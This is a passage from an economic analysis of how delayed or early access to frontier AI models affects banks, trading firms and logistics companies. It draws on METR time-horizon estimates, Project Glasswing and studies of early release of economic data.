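| 14 days | 9% | 24.7 hours | 17% |
| 30 days | 21% | 22.3 hours | 36% |
| 90 days | 77% | 15.3 hours | All of it |

Models improve in steps, so the 21% gap is an average over the whole release cycle (a geometric average, since the growth is exponential). At METR's pace, 12 weeks of progress lengthens the horizon by about 70%. A firm that gets each version 30 days late therefore spends 30 days a full step behind and the other 54 days of the cycle level with everyone else. With a delay of 90 days, the firm never catches up, because the next version comes out before it has received the last one.

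The 12-week period is also only one example. Mythos Preview was the newest model of its line for nine weeks, and 30 days is nearly half of that time. Mythos 5 was offline for two weeks after June 12, so its early users had it for less than 12 weeks. Other developers also release models in between, so a bank that cannot get Anthropic's latest model may be able to use OpenAI's.

The doubling time is fairly certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That would put the 30-day gap between 19% and 23%. In January, METR (2026) estimated a longer doubling time of about 131 days for models since 2023, which gives a gap of 17%. The horizons of individual models are much less certain. A consistent error in the human times could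 more than double or halve them, which would change the hours in the table but barely affect the percentages.

A 21% longer time horizon does not mean 21% more skill or profit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that models progress from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. This matters less at today's horizons, because Fithian also found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length above half an hour. The larger problem is that METR's tasks are mostly software work. Nobody has published a comparable doubling time for pricing bonds or scheduling cranes, so the percentages apply best to firms that would use a new model to write code.

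### What banks could do with Mythos

*Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in April some banks without Mythos Preview questioned whether JPMorgan had received an advantage. Reuters' source expected someone to raise the matter with the Treasury. In a June letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026), Representative Maxine Waters asked six large banks what standards they had met to join Project Glasswing, apart from being large enough to endanger the global financial system. She also asked how they were sharing the flaws they found and the fixes they developed.

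The financial companies known to have had the model by early June were the five large banks and infrastructure operators such as Swift. None was a hedge fund or a specialist high-speed trading firm, but most holders' names are private.

Glasswing's terms limited partners to cybersecurity work, which left little room for a trading advantage. A bank that used the model to forecast share prices or write trading strategies would have gone beyond those terms. From June 9, competitors outside the programme could use Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. This gave them much the same tool as JPMorgan for market research or ordinary programming, except during the weeks when Fable 5 was offline for everyone.

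The banks' known gains were in security. Mythos was finding hundreds to thousands of low and moderate flaws and was especially good at combining several minor flaws into a serious attack, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026). In some cases banks patched in days what they might previously have left for weeks, but this work might require them to take systems offline more often. Regulators paused some cybersecurity examinations of the largest banks so those banks could concentrate on repairs, Noonan and colleagues reported.

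The large banks also told smaller ones what they were finding, which they would have had less reason to do if they had seen security mainly as a competitive advantage. A successful attack on one bank can spread to others through shared software and payments, so each bank gains when the rest are safer. Access alone might not have helped small banks much. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's best public model, and one of Reuters' sources said smaller banks lacked the processing power to use it.

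OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 is more likely to have given companies a commercial head start. Customers in the preview could connect their own software to the model 13 days before the public could, but outsiders cannot tell whether any of them were banks or trading firms.

### Early access to economic data

No published study appears to measure how early access to a frontier model affects trading profits. The closest evidence comes from cases where some people received economic data before everyone else.

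The University of Michigan surveys American households about their confidence in the economy, and the resulting index can move share prices. Thomson Reuters bought the exclusive right to distribute the index in 2007. It published the index at 9:55 a.m. but sent it two seconds earlier to about a dozen high-speed traders, who each paid more than $6,000 a month. *Early peek advantage* (Hu, Pan and Wang, 2017) studied 54 of these releases from January 2009 to June 2013, using trades in futures on the S&P 500 share index.

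In the first of the two seconds, traders exchanged 2,855 contracts on average, compared with 87 per second on days without news. After bad news the price fell by about 0.1% in that second, and 89% of the fall came in the first 200 milliseconds. The price did not drift noticeably after 9:55, so investors who traded after that got a price that already reflected the news.

Thomson Reuters stopped the early sale in July 2013, under pressure from New York's attorney general. This let Hu and colleagues compare the index before and after the change, and with two business surveys that everyone had always received at once. Without the early sale, prices kept drifting for several seconds after a release. Hu and colleagues concluded that the early sale had made prices adjust faster, and that the fast traders had mostly traded with one another.

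Other studies are less reassuring. *Tiered Information Disclosure* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) examined individual Nasdaq shares around the same early releases and found that some traders made substantial profits in the two seconds. It warned that this might raise costs for everyone else, because people offer worse prices when they may be trading with someone better informed. Rice Business describes research on company press releases, which found that subscribers who saw the news early had an advantage and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. Early access can therefore make prices accurate sooner while still causing losses for those who trade against the people who have it.

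The advantage can also last longer than a fraction of a second. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, once sent company filings to a small group of investors before the public got them. Jackson, Jiang and Mitts found in *How Quickly Do Markets Learn* that prices took minutes to absorb this information. The speed depended more on how long the investors could expect their lead to last than on how long it actually lasted. The announced length of a model's access window might likewise affect how quickly a partner acts on what it learns.

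### When officials see the data first

Britain used to give ministers and their advisers official statistics 24 hours before publication, so they could prepare their comments. This is closer to agency access than the Michigan sale was, because the recipients were not supposed to trade. The number of people who received gross domestic product figures in advance rose from ten or eleven in 2006 to around 50 by 2015. More than 100 people could see some of the data in advance.

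*Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading* (Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe, 2022) examines the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar from 2012 to 2019. Britain ended most early access to official statistics for officials in July 2017. Until then, the pound began moving in the right direction about half an hour before figures for inflation, industrial production and retail sales were published. This early movement made up about 42% of the total price change on average. It weakened significantly after officials lost early access, and the market then reacted more strongly when the figures were published.

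A Wall Street Journal analysis, described in PublicTechnology's *Government under pressure to restrict pre-release access to statistics*, covered 207 British statistical releases from 2011 to 2016. The figures differed from analysts' forecasts in 172 of them, and in 59.7% of those cases markets had moved in the right direction before the release. Random price movements would have been in the right direction about half the time, so the suspicious excess is about ten percentage points.

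Although neither analysis identified anyone leaking, the weaker early movement after July 2017 is strong evidence that leaks had played a part. Some traders may have forecast well using their own data, but they could still do so after that date, so forecasting alone would not explain the change.

The same could happen with models. An official who tests an unreleased model might learn that it can do the work of a listed software company's main product. Anyone who heard this could sell the company's shares before the launch. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and the order calls for nondisclosure rules and precautions against insiders. The British experience suggests that such rules work less well as the list of recipients grows.

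### Why a model is unlike a piece of news

A statistic loses its trading value once the price has moved, but a fund can use a model on new problems every day and keep the software the model writes. The 200 milliseconds in the Michigan study therefore can't be used to estimate how long a lead from a model would last. Skill also matters more with a model, since two traders who see the same bad number will both sell, but they may build very different things with the same model.

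Hu and colleagues also assumed that ordinary investors knew about the early sale and could stay out of the market for two seconds. Nobody can stop trading for 30 days. US officials have not published the list of trusted partners, so other investors would not know whom to avoid.

A dozen fast traders competing with one another used up the value of the Michigan index almost at once, and competition among early recipients of a model would probably have a similar effect. If 20 trading firms received the same model, they would probably find many of the same opportunities and compete away much of the profit. A single firm could keep that profit until the others got access. A very short list of partners is therefore more worrying for trading than a long one, although a short list is better for preventing leaks.

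Repeated periods of early access can add up to a lasting advantage. Suppose a fund is the only one with a new model for 30 days and earns an extra $100,000 a day with it. The fund makes an extra $3 million before other funds get the model and the extra profit disappears. One such gain changes little. But if the fund gets four models a year this way, it makes an extra $12 million a year, which it can spend on staff and data that it keeps after the others catch up.

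Proprietary data may be a more durable advantage than early access to a model, because competitors can buy the model once it goes on sale but can't buy the data. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) points out that frontier models need proprietary information to work better in specialised industries. A bank with 20 years of its own loan records could make better credit decisions with last month's model than a newcomer could with this month's. Banks are wary of sharing their data with AI developers because it could help train future competitors.

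### Carriers, ports and freight software

Logistics companies barely appear in the public record of early access. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it listed logistics networks among the systems that depend on flawed software, and transport hubs among past targets of cyberattacks. But none of the partners it named was a carrier, a port operator or a maker of freight software. Anthropic's June list of newly covered industries did not include transport, though some unnamed members may work in logistics. No public figures show that a logistics company gained or lost business because of when it received a model.

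The operational effects described here are inferred from how trading and logistics companies work. A carrier might use a new model to plan routes, prepare customs papers or predict when a ship will arrive. It would first have to connect the model to its booking and tracking systems, test the results and train its dispatchers. Even security specialists with early access needed some preparation. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters that his team spent "a solid entire weekend" working out how to use Mythos before looking for any bugs, and then had to build a method around it.

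The companies that adopt models fastest lose the most from a delay. Suppose a carrier needs six months for its first installation. It can do nearly all of that work with an older model and switch to the new one near the end, so a 30-day delay at the start may not slow it down. By the time the carrier finishes, the developer will probably have launched two more versions. A trading firm whose software already works with several models might need only a week to adopt a new one. If the firm got a model at launch, it could use it for 77 of the 84 days before the next version. With a 30-day delay, it could use it for 47 days, 39% fewer.

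Hayes and colleagues advise companies to build systems that let them swap one model for another, and not to promise customers features that depend on an unreleased model. A carrier that follows this advice can keep operating while its access to a new model is delayed, although its dispatchers may have to wait for better route plans.

The wait should matter little for most business uses, because companies already have highly capable models for work such as document review. George Ng, co-founder of the content-moderation company GGWP, made this argument in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. He expected cybersecurity and defence users to be more sensitive to delays. Much of a freight company's office work resembles Ng's examples. Planning a whole port's traffic is harder, and a better model might improve it noticeably, but nobody has published a comparison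 of successive frontier models on that task.

A carrier that gets a new model later misses small, steady savings from better routes. It also repairs security flaws later, which leaves it more exposed to rare but expensive attacks. Suppose a carrier spends $10 million a month on fuel and the model would cut that by 0.5%. A month's delay then costs it $50,000. Suppose it also faces a 1-in-500 chance each month of an attack that would cost $100 million, and that repairing flaws a month earlier would halve the chance for that month. The delay then costs another $100,000 on average. Most carriers in that position would lose only the fuel savings, but one might lose $100 million. These figures are invented, and real ones would depend on how many flaws the new model finds that older ones miss.

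Carriers and ports can get much of this protection from their suppliers' patches, without having the model. But no outside supplier will patch software that a port or carrier wrote for itself, perhaps decades ago. Banks found Mythos particularly good at finding flaws in proprietary code, which led them to upgrade aging systems. A port with similar code and no access would have to search it with a publicly available model, hire a security firm that has the stronger one, or wait.
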